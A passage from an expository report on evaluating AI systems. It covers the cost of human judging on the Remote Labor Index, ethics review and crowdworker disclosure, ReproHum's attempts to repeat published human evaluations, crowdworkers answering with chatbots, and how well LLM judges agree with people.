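At the $70 an hour used above, judging one agent would cost about $9,600. That is a lot for a university group, but running the agent can cost more. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a $150 limit per project for Claude Fable 5, or up to $36,000 for the whole index. Even a third of that budget, $12,000, would be more than the cost of judging the agent's work.

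Human judging nevertheless limits how often the index can cover new systems. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, calls manual evaluation "time-consuming and expensive" on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard and says this makes it difficult to test new agents frequently. The leaderboard listed 15 entries by July 2026. At 137 hours each, they represent about 2,050 hours of judging, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

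Scores have risen quickly since the launch:

| Agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Anthropic reported the 41.3%, and the other figures come from the index's own team. The agents' set-up and budgets also improved over this period, so the increase is not due to the models alone.

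Judging probably becomes more expensive as agents improve, because evaluators can reject a corrupt file or an eight-second video in moments but have to inspect plausible work closely before accepting it. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between evaluators to fall as deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time. They also audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful, which meant six projects for the best agent at launch and would mean about 99 for an agent with a 41.3% success rate.

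The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. The team tuned this evaluator on four earlier agents so that its overall pass rate matched the human figure of 3.3%. It then passed far too many projects by newer agents, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for human evaluators.

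In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The automated judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it could save money for someone who only wants to know which agent is better. It can't replace people for measuring how much of the work AI can do.

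### When judges count as research subjects

A human study may also need approval. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) oversees research on human subjects, and many other countries have similar committees. Whether a participant counts as a human subject depends largely on whether the researchers collect information about that person. They do so when they count a patient's mistakes in sorting pills, but a doctor who says which summary is better is giving them information about the summaries.

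The boundary is not always clear, and two universities could reasonably treat the same study differently. If the researchers also ask the doctors' ages and analyse whether older doctors prefer longer summaries, they are studying the doctors. Hawkins and Mittelstadt distinguish research on crowdworkers' behaviour from paid work such as labelling or rating, and cite earlier papers that found it unclear how US rules apply to such work.

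They also counted the disclosures in accepted papers whose researchers had collected new data from crowdworkers. The psychology papers serve as a comparison because that field has a long tradition of ethics review.

| Papers using crowdworkers | Number | Mention ethics review | Mention pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 34 | 18% | 12% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 48 | 19% | 54% |
| ICLR 2020 | 23 | 9% | 13% |
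| ICLR 2021 | 40 | 3% | 13% |
| ICLR 2022 | 24 | 13% | 21% |
| Springer psychology journals 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% |

In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist that asked authors for the instructions they gave participants, any risks and ethics approvals, and the hourly wage and total spent on pay. The share of papers mentioning pay rose from 12% to 54% in one year, while mentions of ethics review barely changed. ICLR, another of the largest conferences, adopted a more general code of ethics the same year. The code told authors to assess and report the need for ethical approval, including for annotators, but did not ask about pay, and disclosure changed much less. The numbers are small, but specific questions seem to get more answers than general principles.

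Psychology papers and NeurIPS papers differ in how often they mention ethics review partly because they do different types of work. About 95% of the psychology papers studied behaviour, while 70% of the NeurIPS papers used crowdworkers to evaluate outputs. Of the 22 NeurIPS papers that studied behaviour, 45% mentioned ethics review.

Ethics review is probably only a small part of why researchers leave out human evaluation. Most of these papers used crowdworkers without mentioning a review, and psychologists routinely run human studies even though they go through review much more often. The technical researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues also rated ethics compliance well below lack of time as an obstacle. Review could matter more for a user study with patients, or for a team with a conference deadline in three weeks.

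Patient privacy can be a bigger obstacle than whether the judges need ethics review. Even if crowdworkers needed no review, the hospital could not post 200 patients' letters on a crowdsourcing platform as they are. It would have to remove identifying details first or use staff who already have access, and either would add to the cost.

### What conferences ask for and what reviewers reward

The NeurIPS questions apply only to papers that used crowdworkers or human subjects. The programme chairs wanted to encourage reproducibility, transparency, ethical research and attention to social impact, and disclosure serves those aims. Requiring every paper to include human evaluation would make little sense at a conference that also publishes mathematical proofs and systems whose answers a program can check.

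But a checklist could include a more targeted question, such as whether a paper that calls its outputs "readable" or "helpful" has evidence from readers or users. Reviewers of speech-synthesis papers already get somewhat similar advice.

Human evaluation was not a condition of acceptance at the big machine-learning conferences. Based on Hawkins and Mittelstadt's counts, about 100 of the 6,662 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 (1.5%) used crowdworkers for a new evaluation, as did 73 of 2,404 ICLR papers (3.0%). Other papers may have used experts, students or the authors themselves as evaluators, and many had no outputs that people could usefully judge.

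The counts don't show whether a human study improves a paper's chances of acceptance, because they include only accepted papers. ICLR would be a good place to find out, since it also publishes the reviews of rejected submissions. Someone could compare the scores of similar papers with and without human evaluation, and count how often reviewers request or praise it. Well-funded teams may be more likely both to run human studies and to write strong papers, so a simple difference in acceptance rates would probably exaggerate how much a human study helps.

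### How much cost explains

Cost is a convincing reason to leave people out when the judges must be specialists, when the systems are nearly equal or when a team has dozens of versions to test. The study can then cost tens of thousands of dollars. Cost is a much less convincing reason when ordinary readers could judge the outputs and the claimed improvement is large. Detecting a 60:40 preference takes about six and a half hours of judging, which costs $129 with crowdworkers. An author could also do the judging alone in a day, with the systems' names hidden, which would provide weaker evidence than independent judges but better evidence than none.

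About half of the papers on long-form text generation have no human evaluation, not even a small one. The researchers' time is a better explanation than the judges' pay, because a study of any size needs instructions, recruitment and analysis. Software can do some of this work. Morrison and colleagues' tool, free to use since 2022, launches a crowdsourced test with one command, pays the participants and analyses the results. Someone still has to decide what to ask and whom to recruit.

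Researchers rarely report the uncertainty of their human scores or do a power analysis, even though both take minutes once they have the data or a plan. A lack of money or time doesn't explain these omissions either, so habit and weak expectations must account for much of the problem.

The most important factor may be how human evaluation compares with using a language model instead. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, call human evaluation expensive, difficult to scale and challenging to reproduce, and test whether language models can stand in for participants in studies of explanations. They present this as a complement to user testing, not a replacement. But a team that can get a publishable result from an LLM judge for $26 in an afternoon has little reason to spend $500 and another week on a human study, even if it can easily afford one.

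## Attempts to repeat published human evaluations

Researchers can test whether human judgements are reliable enough to be worth collecting by repeating a published evaluation with new judges. If the judgements are too unreliable, repeats will often produce a different winner. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for experiments to repeat, but found that most were impossible to repeat because the papers did not say exactly what the researchers had done.

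### Finding experiments to repeat

They searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 at the ACL's main conference and in its journal, TACL, and found 177 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". They dropped 61 of these, mostly because the papers reported no new human evaluation, which left 116. The 61 included six that would have cost more than $2,000 to repeat and nine that followed people over time or needed specialists such as doctors.

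About 5% of the 116 papers came with enough public information to repeat the experiment. Authors usually named the dataset and the task, but often left out how many people took part or what instructions they received. Belz and colleagues then emailed the authors, up to three times each. They received replies for 45 papers, and for 20 of those the authors could supply the outputs that the judges had seen and the other essential information. Those 20 make up 17% of the 116 papers, which the abstract rounds up to "about 20%". Five of the 20 still had gaps, so only 15 (13%) were complete.

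*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, reports that when authors replied but could not help, the most common reason was that they had left their positions, usually as graduate students, and the files were gone. Some authors in commercial research groups could not share details for business reasons.

To check the 5% figure, the team drew 20 new papers at random from a larger set and found the outputs and the judges' form for only one. That matches the first estimate, but with so few papers the true rate could be as high as 25%. The figure also measures how well evaluations were documented, and a badly documented evaluation may still have picked the right system.

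### How the repeats turned out

This work was part of ReproHum, a project in which more than 20 labs repeat human evaluations from published language-technology papers. Each lab repeats the judgments of one quality, such as fluency, on one dataset. Two labs are meant to repeat each experiment without discussing it with each other. Two rounds of results have come out since the redesign that followed the early difficulties, in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). The organisers expected the 2025 round to be the last.

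The organisers compare each repeat with the original in several ways, but two measures are enough to follow the results. The first, CV*, shows how far apart a system's scores are. It is the standard deviation of the scores across the experiments divided by their mean, given as a percentage and corrected for having only two or three scores. The organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good and one above about 30 poor. The second measure is the share of system pairs that come out in the same order in the original and the repeat.

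A repeat evaluation can produce quite different scores but the same ranking. In one experiment, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The original judges gave the new system 4.71, an older one 4.08 and human-written questions 4.95. The judges in the repeat gave them 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38. These judges were much stricter, so CV* averaged a mediocre 26, but they put all three in the same order, which is usually what a paper's conclusion depends on.

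Adding up the published results gives these totals:

| Round | Experiments | Repeats | System pairs in the original order | Repeats where every pair held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 14 | 87 of 113 (77%) | 6 |
| 2025 | 6 | 8 | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5 |
| Both | 15 | 22 | 116 of 154 (75%) | 11 |

Judges who answered at random would match the original order about half the time, so 75% is clearly better than chance, but it is lower than most readers of a results table would assume.

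Some of the failures hardly matter. In one experiment, people counted needless repetitions in the output of six systems. When a second lab reran the experiment, four of the 15 pairs of systems changed order. In all four pairs, both systems had zero or one repetition in the original count, and three of the pairs had been tied. The two systems with the most repetitions originally, 79 and 41, were again far worse than the rest, although the second lab counted about twice as many.

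ReproHum's sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because the project could only repeat experiments whose authors had kept their files and agreed to help, and those authors are likely to be more careful than average. The results looked worse in five earlier repeats that Belz and colleagues collected in 2023, none of which fully reproduced the original ranking.

### Where large differences disappeared

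A few failures were much more serious. In an experiment on scientific definitions, two judges checked the output of three systems for factual errors. Both judges found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of the third's. When two new judges repeated the task, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. Language models given the same task ranked the systems in the original order, so Belz and colleagues think the original result is more likely to be right. It is hard to be confident about this because each experiment had only two judges.

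Repeats can also contradict each other. In another original study, three judges ranked explanations of fact-checks by how much of the important information they covered, and put the human-written ones first. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated this with three new judges and got the same order. A second lab also used three judges, but they ranked the human-written explanations last.

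Small panels are a plausible cause of poor repeatability. Belz and colleagues list 26 experiments from the 2023 to 2025 rounds. Of the 14 with at least seven judges, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of the 11 that used six or fewer throughout, only three did. The comparison is not controlled, since many of the large panels were also crowdworkers answering simple questions, which are easier to repeat. Still, it is worrying that published papers most often use three annotators.

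### Mistakes by the researchers

Judges are not the only source of error. When ReproHum's organisers prepared their first six experiments, they found flaws in five of them. By the time Thomson, Reiter and Belz wrote up the problem in 2024, they had found flaws in every experiment they tried to repeat. Reiter, in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, summarises what went wrong:

- Code showed crowdworkers the wrong texts or combined their answers incorrectly.
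- Badly designed forms led people to enter the wrong data.
- Researchers removed outliers inappropriately or excluded participants ad hoc.
- Numbers in the paper differed from the experimental results.
- Researchers revealed crowdworkers' IDs.

The last of these is an ethical failure that leaves the scores intact, so "every experiment had flaws" does not mean every result was wrong. But a small bug can erase a real finding. Suppose the hospital's developers show judges 200 pairs of summaries, with the new version on the left in a random half of them, and people prefer the new version 60% of the time. The analysis script mistakenly counts every vote for "left" as a vote for the new version. When the new version was on the left, it correctly gets 60 of 100 votes. When it was on the right, it gets the 40 votes meant for the old version. That adds up to 100 votes out of 200, so the paper reports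 a tie.

Readers could not detect this from the paper, because the judges would agree with each other just as much if they all saw each pair in the same order. Something similar may have happened in the fact-checking experiment. Both labs that repeated it had the original judges' raw answers, but neither could calculate the published scores from them, and the two labs' results did not match each other.

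Peer reviewers rarely have the code or the time to find such errors. Reiter cites Carlisle, who analysed papers submitted to a medical journal and judged 1% of them worthless from reading the papers, but 26% after seeing the detailed data. Reiter suspects that the share in language technology is at least as high. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose defining every step in advance and letting software run as much of the experiment as possible, since many mistakes come from manual work.

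These flaws are a weak reason to replace human evaluators with metrics. Experiments that use metrics also depend on scripts and hand-copied tables, and Reiter thinks these experiments may be just as flawed.

### Who judges and how researchers ask

Training the judges may make a large difference. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated a test of systems that rewrite a sentence to sound more positive. Judges scored from 0 to 100 how much of the original meaning survived, ignoring the change in tone. The original study used six professional annotators, who first rated ten practice examples and asked questions about the instructions. Onderková and colleagues had to use crowdworkers and could not hold a practice session.

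The original top system's score fell from about 90 to 46, which put it last, and human-written sentences rose to first place. The crowdworkers barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.10. Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing practice session was the cause, because ignoring a change in tone while judging meaning is not intuitive. But the type of judge also changed, and people may expect more of AI than they did in 2021, when the original evaluation took place. The original paper did not report agreement, so it is unknown whether the professionals agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did.

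Crowdworkers can sometimes substitute for experts. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Snow and others, which found that pooled judgements from non-experts could match experts' in quality on several language tasks. Pooling helps when each person has some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so it would not help ten crowdworkers who have never heard of warfarin to recognise an overdose of it.

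The rating scale seems to matter too. In ReproHum's list, seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11 gave judges three or fewer possible answers. Experiments that compared systems with each other had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for those that scored each output separately. Part of that difference may come from how CV* is calculated. The formula shifts the scale to start at zero and then divides by the mean, so on a preference scale from −100 to 100, a score near the middle counts as about 100, which makes CV* smaller. One paraphrasing system scored −6 in the original and −3 and +1 in the repeats, and its CV* was only 4.7. But the systems kept the same order in both repeats, so the result was stable.

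Wording can leave judges unsure what to rate. In the readability experiment on children's stories, judges had to rate readability, defined as correct grammar and clear language, but Belz and Thomson count readability, grammar and clarity as three different qualities. A judge who sees a clear question with a grammatical slip could reasonably give it a 5 or a 3. The effort a task demands also affects the answers. In experiments for a dissertation, Beck found that annotators were less likely to correct an existing label if flagging an error meant supplying the right value. Researchers who ask for corrections may therefore underestimate the number of errors in their data.

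The order in which judges see items can also affect their ratings. Judges get better with practice and worse with fatigue, and a terrible summary can make the next one look good. Researchers can easily deal with this by randomising the order or balancing it across judges. Yet Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, found that only 24 of 173 papers with human evaluation (14%) described any method of reducing such biases. ReproHum's labs copied the original designs instead of varying them, so their results do not show how large order effects are.

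### Crowdworkers who answer with chatbots

Crowdworkers earn more if they finish faster, so they have an incentive to let a chatbot write their answers. Estimates of how many do so vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite an early estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one to summarise a text, a task well suited to chatbots. In the summer of 2025, they gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs. They estimate that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a rival platform, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk used a language model for at least one written answer.

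Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) got a similar figure for Prolific with a larger sample in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. They logged keystrokes in three studies with 928 participants. Their tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, and they then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text. About 9% of participants had submitted something they could not have typed, even though the studies tried to deter this.

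This method has an advantage over judging the style of the text because it relies on what the person did. However, it cannot show where pasted text came from, and it misses anyone who reads a chatbot's answer and types it out. Few researchers seem to use anything this systematic. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot answers, only five had used automatic detection tools, and six had kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

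Efforts to stop crowd workers from using language models work only partly. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), researchers divided 720 workers among nine conditions. Asking people not to use a language model, and showing the text as an image so they could not copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Xu and Malkin found no use among 50 Prolific workers whom they only asked to avoid AI. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the answers got worse.

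A study that Prolific paid for was more reassuring. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool correctly identified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. The study concluded that chatbots were not yet infiltrating online surveys, although the tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from one company. This may not conflict with the keystroke studies, since Xu and Malkin saw a lot of pasting but no AI agents. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes people who use a chatbot for part of a task from those who let an agent do all of it.

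Nearly all of these figures are about written answers. Someone who only has to click on the better of two summaries gains less from a chatbot, so chatbot use may be less common in rating tasks.

When human judges use a chatbot to answer, the damage to a study depends on what the chatbot's answers look like. Chatbots systematically favor some answers over others, and adding judges who use the same chatbot reinforces that bias. Random answers would do less harm. If 9% of judges effectively answered at random, a true 60:40 preference would show up as 59:41, and a study would need about a fifth more comparisons to detect it. The worst case is a study that uses people to check an LLM judge. If some of those people pass the question to a similar model, part of the apparent agreement between the LLM judge and humans will be agreement between similar models.

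### Separating the sources of disagreement

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, two researchers who study online data say they worry more about careless participants than about chatbots. One of them, Sulik, blames frustrating and boring surveys, and advises researchers to take their own survey before giving it to anyone else.

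Careless judges disagree with others, but so do careful judges who interpret the instructions differently or want different things from a summary. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers can't tell the causes apart from an agreement score alone, though they can with a few extra steps.

Researchers can show each judge some items twice, with a long gap in between. A judge who prefers summary A in the morning and summary B in the afternoon is probably guessing or not paying attention. The team can reasonably replace that judge if it set the rule for doing so before seeing the results.

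If judges are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the instructions are the next thing to check. For example, one doctor might mark a summary as incomplete because it leaves out a normal blood test, while another thinks only abnormal results need to be included. Discussing some practice items and adding a rule about normal results should remove most of that disagreement. The team then has to repeat the judging under the new rule.

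The remaining disagreement is probably a real difference of opinion. One patient wants to know every risk of a drug, while another finds the list frightening. Training could make them agree, but only by teaching one of them not to answer honestly. A majority vote also hides disagreement. If 30% of patients find a summary frightening, the hospital should know that, but a majority vote would record the summary as fine.

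### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Judges can all agree and still be wrong. Three crowdworkers may each give a fluent medical summary top marks for accuracy without noticing that it lists a dose ten times too high, and their kappa could still be perfect. Two workers who paste the same question into the same chatbot will also tend to agree, and a researcher who checks only agreement will consider them the best judges in the study. To find out whether judgements are valid, researchers have to compare them with something outside the panel, such as errors planted in the summaries.

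A comparison of two systems can be reliable even when agreement between judges is low. Suppose each judge independently has a 60% chance of preferring the better system's summary in every pair. Two judges will then agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Chance agreement is also 52%, because each judge chooses that system 60% of the time, so kappa is zero. Yet the majority of 25 such judgements favours the better system about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

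This is the best reply to the complaint that human judgements are too noisy, and it fits the ReproHum finding that larger panels generally gave more stable results. Belz and Thomson also question whether agreement between annotators is the right measure of an experiment's quality, since scores can vary a lot between repeats even when every conclusion holds.

The reply holds only if the errors are independent, and they are not when the same three annotators judge everything. It also doesn't help a hospital decide whether a particular letter is safe to send.

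Adding judges makes the result less accurate when most of them make the same mistake. If each crowdworker has a 55% chance of preferring a fluent summary that gives the wrong dose, a majority of 101 crowdworkers will prefer it about 84% of the time.

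## Comparisons of human judgement with automatic judges

Human judges are slow and sometimes wrong, so researchers test whether a cheap automatic judge could replace them. They have people and a program score the same outputs, then measure how well the scores agree.

Researchers can measure how well an automatic judge agrees with people in two ways. Item-level agreement is how often the judge and people give the same verdict on a single output. System-level agreement is how closely their rankings of the competing systems match. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists studies that use one or the other. The same judge can look much better on one measure than on the other.

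### Correct rankings from incorrect verdicts

Suppose the hospital has three versions of its letter tool. Doctors and an LLM judge both rate 100 summaries from each version as acceptable or unacceptable. The judge rejects a quarter of the good summaries and accepts a quarter of the bad ones.

| Version | Doctors accept | Good summaries the judge rejects | Bad summaries the judge accepts | Judge accepts |
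|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 15 | 45 |

The judge is wrong about 75 of the 300 summaries but still ranks the versions correctly. This works because it makes mistakes at the same rate for every version:

judge's acceptance rate = f + (t − f) × true acceptance rate

Here t is the share of good summaries the judge accepts (0.75) and f is the share of bad ones it accepts (0.25). If t is larger than f and both are the same for every version, the judge will rank the versions correctly given enough summaries, but it will shrink the differences between them, in this case by half. Like the AI evaluator tried on the Remote Labor Index, this judge could help the hospital choose version A but not find out how many of A's summaries are acceptable.

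The judge can rank the versions incorrectly if its error rates differ between them. Suppose version C uses the same language model as the judge, and the judge accepts 30 of C's bad summaries instead of 15. C's score rises to 60, which puts it ahead of B. Item-level agreement falls only from 75% to 70%, so a researcher looking at that figure alone would probably not notice the problem.

Averaging ratings often improves agreement between people and automatic judges in practice. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges rated how guarded 300 chatbot responses were. The correlation between human and LLM ratings was 0.60 for single responses and 0.78 for the 25 models' average ratings.

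But automatic judges may not rank systems well. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The answers came from nine systems, which gives 36 pairs of systems to order. The last column is calculated from their rank correlations.

| Judge | Item-level kappa | Pairs of systems in the wrong order (of 36) |
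|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

A random ranking would get about 18 pairs wrong, so GPT-6 Luna was barely better than chance at predicting which systems users liked. Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that rankings would be accurate despite low item-level agreement, but the results did not support it.

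The kappas understate the judges' quality. Han and Kim kept only votes that picked a winner, but the judges could also call a tie. They did so in 12–22% of cases, and each tie counted as a disagreement. Each vote also came from a single user, and another user might have voted differently. The rankings are better evidence because they average out much of that noise.

Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that winner in 22 of the 23. Luna found a statistically significant winner in only 14, and half of those were wrong. A team without human votes could not know whether its judge was reliable. Adding a second judge from another company helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, and it left only eight of the 23 comparisons with a result.

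### Agreement across 20 tasks

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using LLMs to judge answers to open-ended questions, for which BLEU and ROUGE are ineffective. How well the judges work depends heavily on what they are judging.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets that people had already judged. They compared the models' judgements with people's, using kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, for ratings on a scale. The table gives some results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average on ratings and tied for the highest on categories. The last column shows how well a single person's judgements matched those of the whole group, where available.

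| What was judged | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | |
| The same, with deceptively attractive wrong answers | Kappa | 0.58 | |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in conversations (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
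| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation (2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was nearly as good as a person at checking summaries but worse than chance on safety, where its kappa was negative. Some models refused to judge unsafe text, and the team replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts would pull kappa towards zero but not below it, so refusals do not explain the negative score.

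The models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts on rating tasks, and they agreed with people more when judging human-written text than machine-written text. Both patterns weaken the case for using an LLM judge instead of specialists to evaluate an AI system.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher on many of the tasks, but results still vary between tasks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models, including Grok 4, rate answers to questions about culture. For task quality, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation between people. For two more subjective qualities of the same answers, it was 58% and 66% as high.

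### How much the set-up matters

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models with different prompts and rating scales. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and a similar number for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set, and 15 had rated each sentence in the toxicity set.

An automatic judge's average score was typically within 0.11 points of the human average on a scale from 1 to 7. Individual ratings were further off, by 0.37 points on average for sentiment and usually by more than half a point for toxicity. Two widely used toxicity classifiers did much worse than the judges, with average scores that were 0.82 and 1.03 points too low.

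Some seemingly harmless choices affected the ratings. The models rated sentences as 0.31 points more toxic on average when the scale ran from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. In the worst case, changing the scale alone moved the average by 0.93 points. No model was reliably the best. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth out of ten in two others.

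The models also marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions after being given the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, but this figure is partly circular because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the 60 judge designs gave it. This rule settled 553 answers, and people decided the other 47. The published numbers imply that the judges were right on only 55–82% of those 47. These were the hardest answers to mark, so that range understates accuracy on the whole set, but 96.5% would overstate it if nearly all the judges made the same mistake on any of the other 553.

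Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. With a short prompt, 81% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers, compared with 52% when the prompt gave detailed instructions and examples. This difference would matter in a hospital, where accepting a wrong dose is far worse than rejecting a good summary.

### Consistent judges and panels of judges

An automatic judge can give the same wrong score every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human annotators, and Llama's were 23 points too high on average.

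Noise in the human scores cannot explain this, because the annotators agreed almost perfectly (average correlation 0.967). But the judges were small and dated, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the best current judges are.

Agreement between different models is only somewhat better evidence of correctness than one model's agreement with itself. Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement within a panel of LLM judges is an unreliable sign of correctness, though companies often treat it as one. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena's own team in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers. When all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Unanimity among twelve judges would suggest a higher rate, although some of the disagreement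 must come from voters with unusual tastes or little patience.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used three datasets in which many people had judged how two short texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. People often disagree about this, so the goal was to reproduce the spread of human answers, such as 60% for one option, 30% for another and 10% for the third. The researchers measured how far the answers of 32 models were from the human spread, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

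Depending on the dataset, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people. Adding an unlimited number of similar models would raise this to 4 at most, because errors that the judges share do not average out. The same is true of three annotators who judge everything. The exact number depends on the purpose, and other ways of counting gave values from about 2 to 6.5, all far below 32.

### Languages with less data

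Most evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual research or for languages with little training data. Twenty-three of them (70%) compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language.

Researchers who compared their automatic judge with people did not always do so in the languages where a check was needed. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with people only in English because English ratings already existed. Eight papers had no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. One of these used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

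Researchers who compared LLM judges with people found problems. Agreement between the two fell for Bengali and Odia when the judges scored answers directly. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and languages with non-Latin scripts. Most of the papers used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well be better at these languages, but a team would need to check their judgements with speakers to know.

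An LLM judge is especially tempting in languages where speakers who can judge the text are hard to find. A hospital that translated its patient summaries into Nepali would still need people who read Nepali to check at least a sample, however well its LLM judge did in English.

### Models as stand-ins for study participants

In November 2026, Kenny and colleagues tested whether models could replace the participants in user studies of explanations, a more ambitious use than asking an LLM judge for its opinion of an output. They adapted five published studies for 14 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, and checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results.

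| Study | Task for participants | What the study compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Say how likely they are to watch a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learn a rule from examples and apply it | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Classify cases with or without AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Change the training data to make a model more accurate | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
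| Loan advice | Say how willing they are to follow advice after a rejection | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The correlations are encouraging, but a positive result from a single model in one of these studies is very weak evidence, because three conditions have only six possible orders and half of those correlate positively with the human order. The results across models are stronger evidence, since 13 of the 14 models had a positive correlation for teaching and all 14 did for reliance, although similar models are likely to be right or wrong together.

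The loan-advice comparison was an easy test, because the models only had to be less willing to follow plans that demanded bigger changes, as people are. The film study dates from 2000, so the models' training data may also have included its results.

Kenny and colleagues use an analogy to explain why rankings can be right even when the scores are inaccurate. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if the difference in temperature is larger than the difference between their errors. But human studies of explanations often find small differences. In the teaching study, participants scored 63.6% with the best type of explanation, 61.4% with the next and 59.0% without any of the special explanations, so fairly small errors could reverse the order.

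In model improvement, the differences in human judgements were also small, and the automatic judges' results varied widely. GPT-5 mini reproduced the human order exactly, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a correlation of −0.5 with it.

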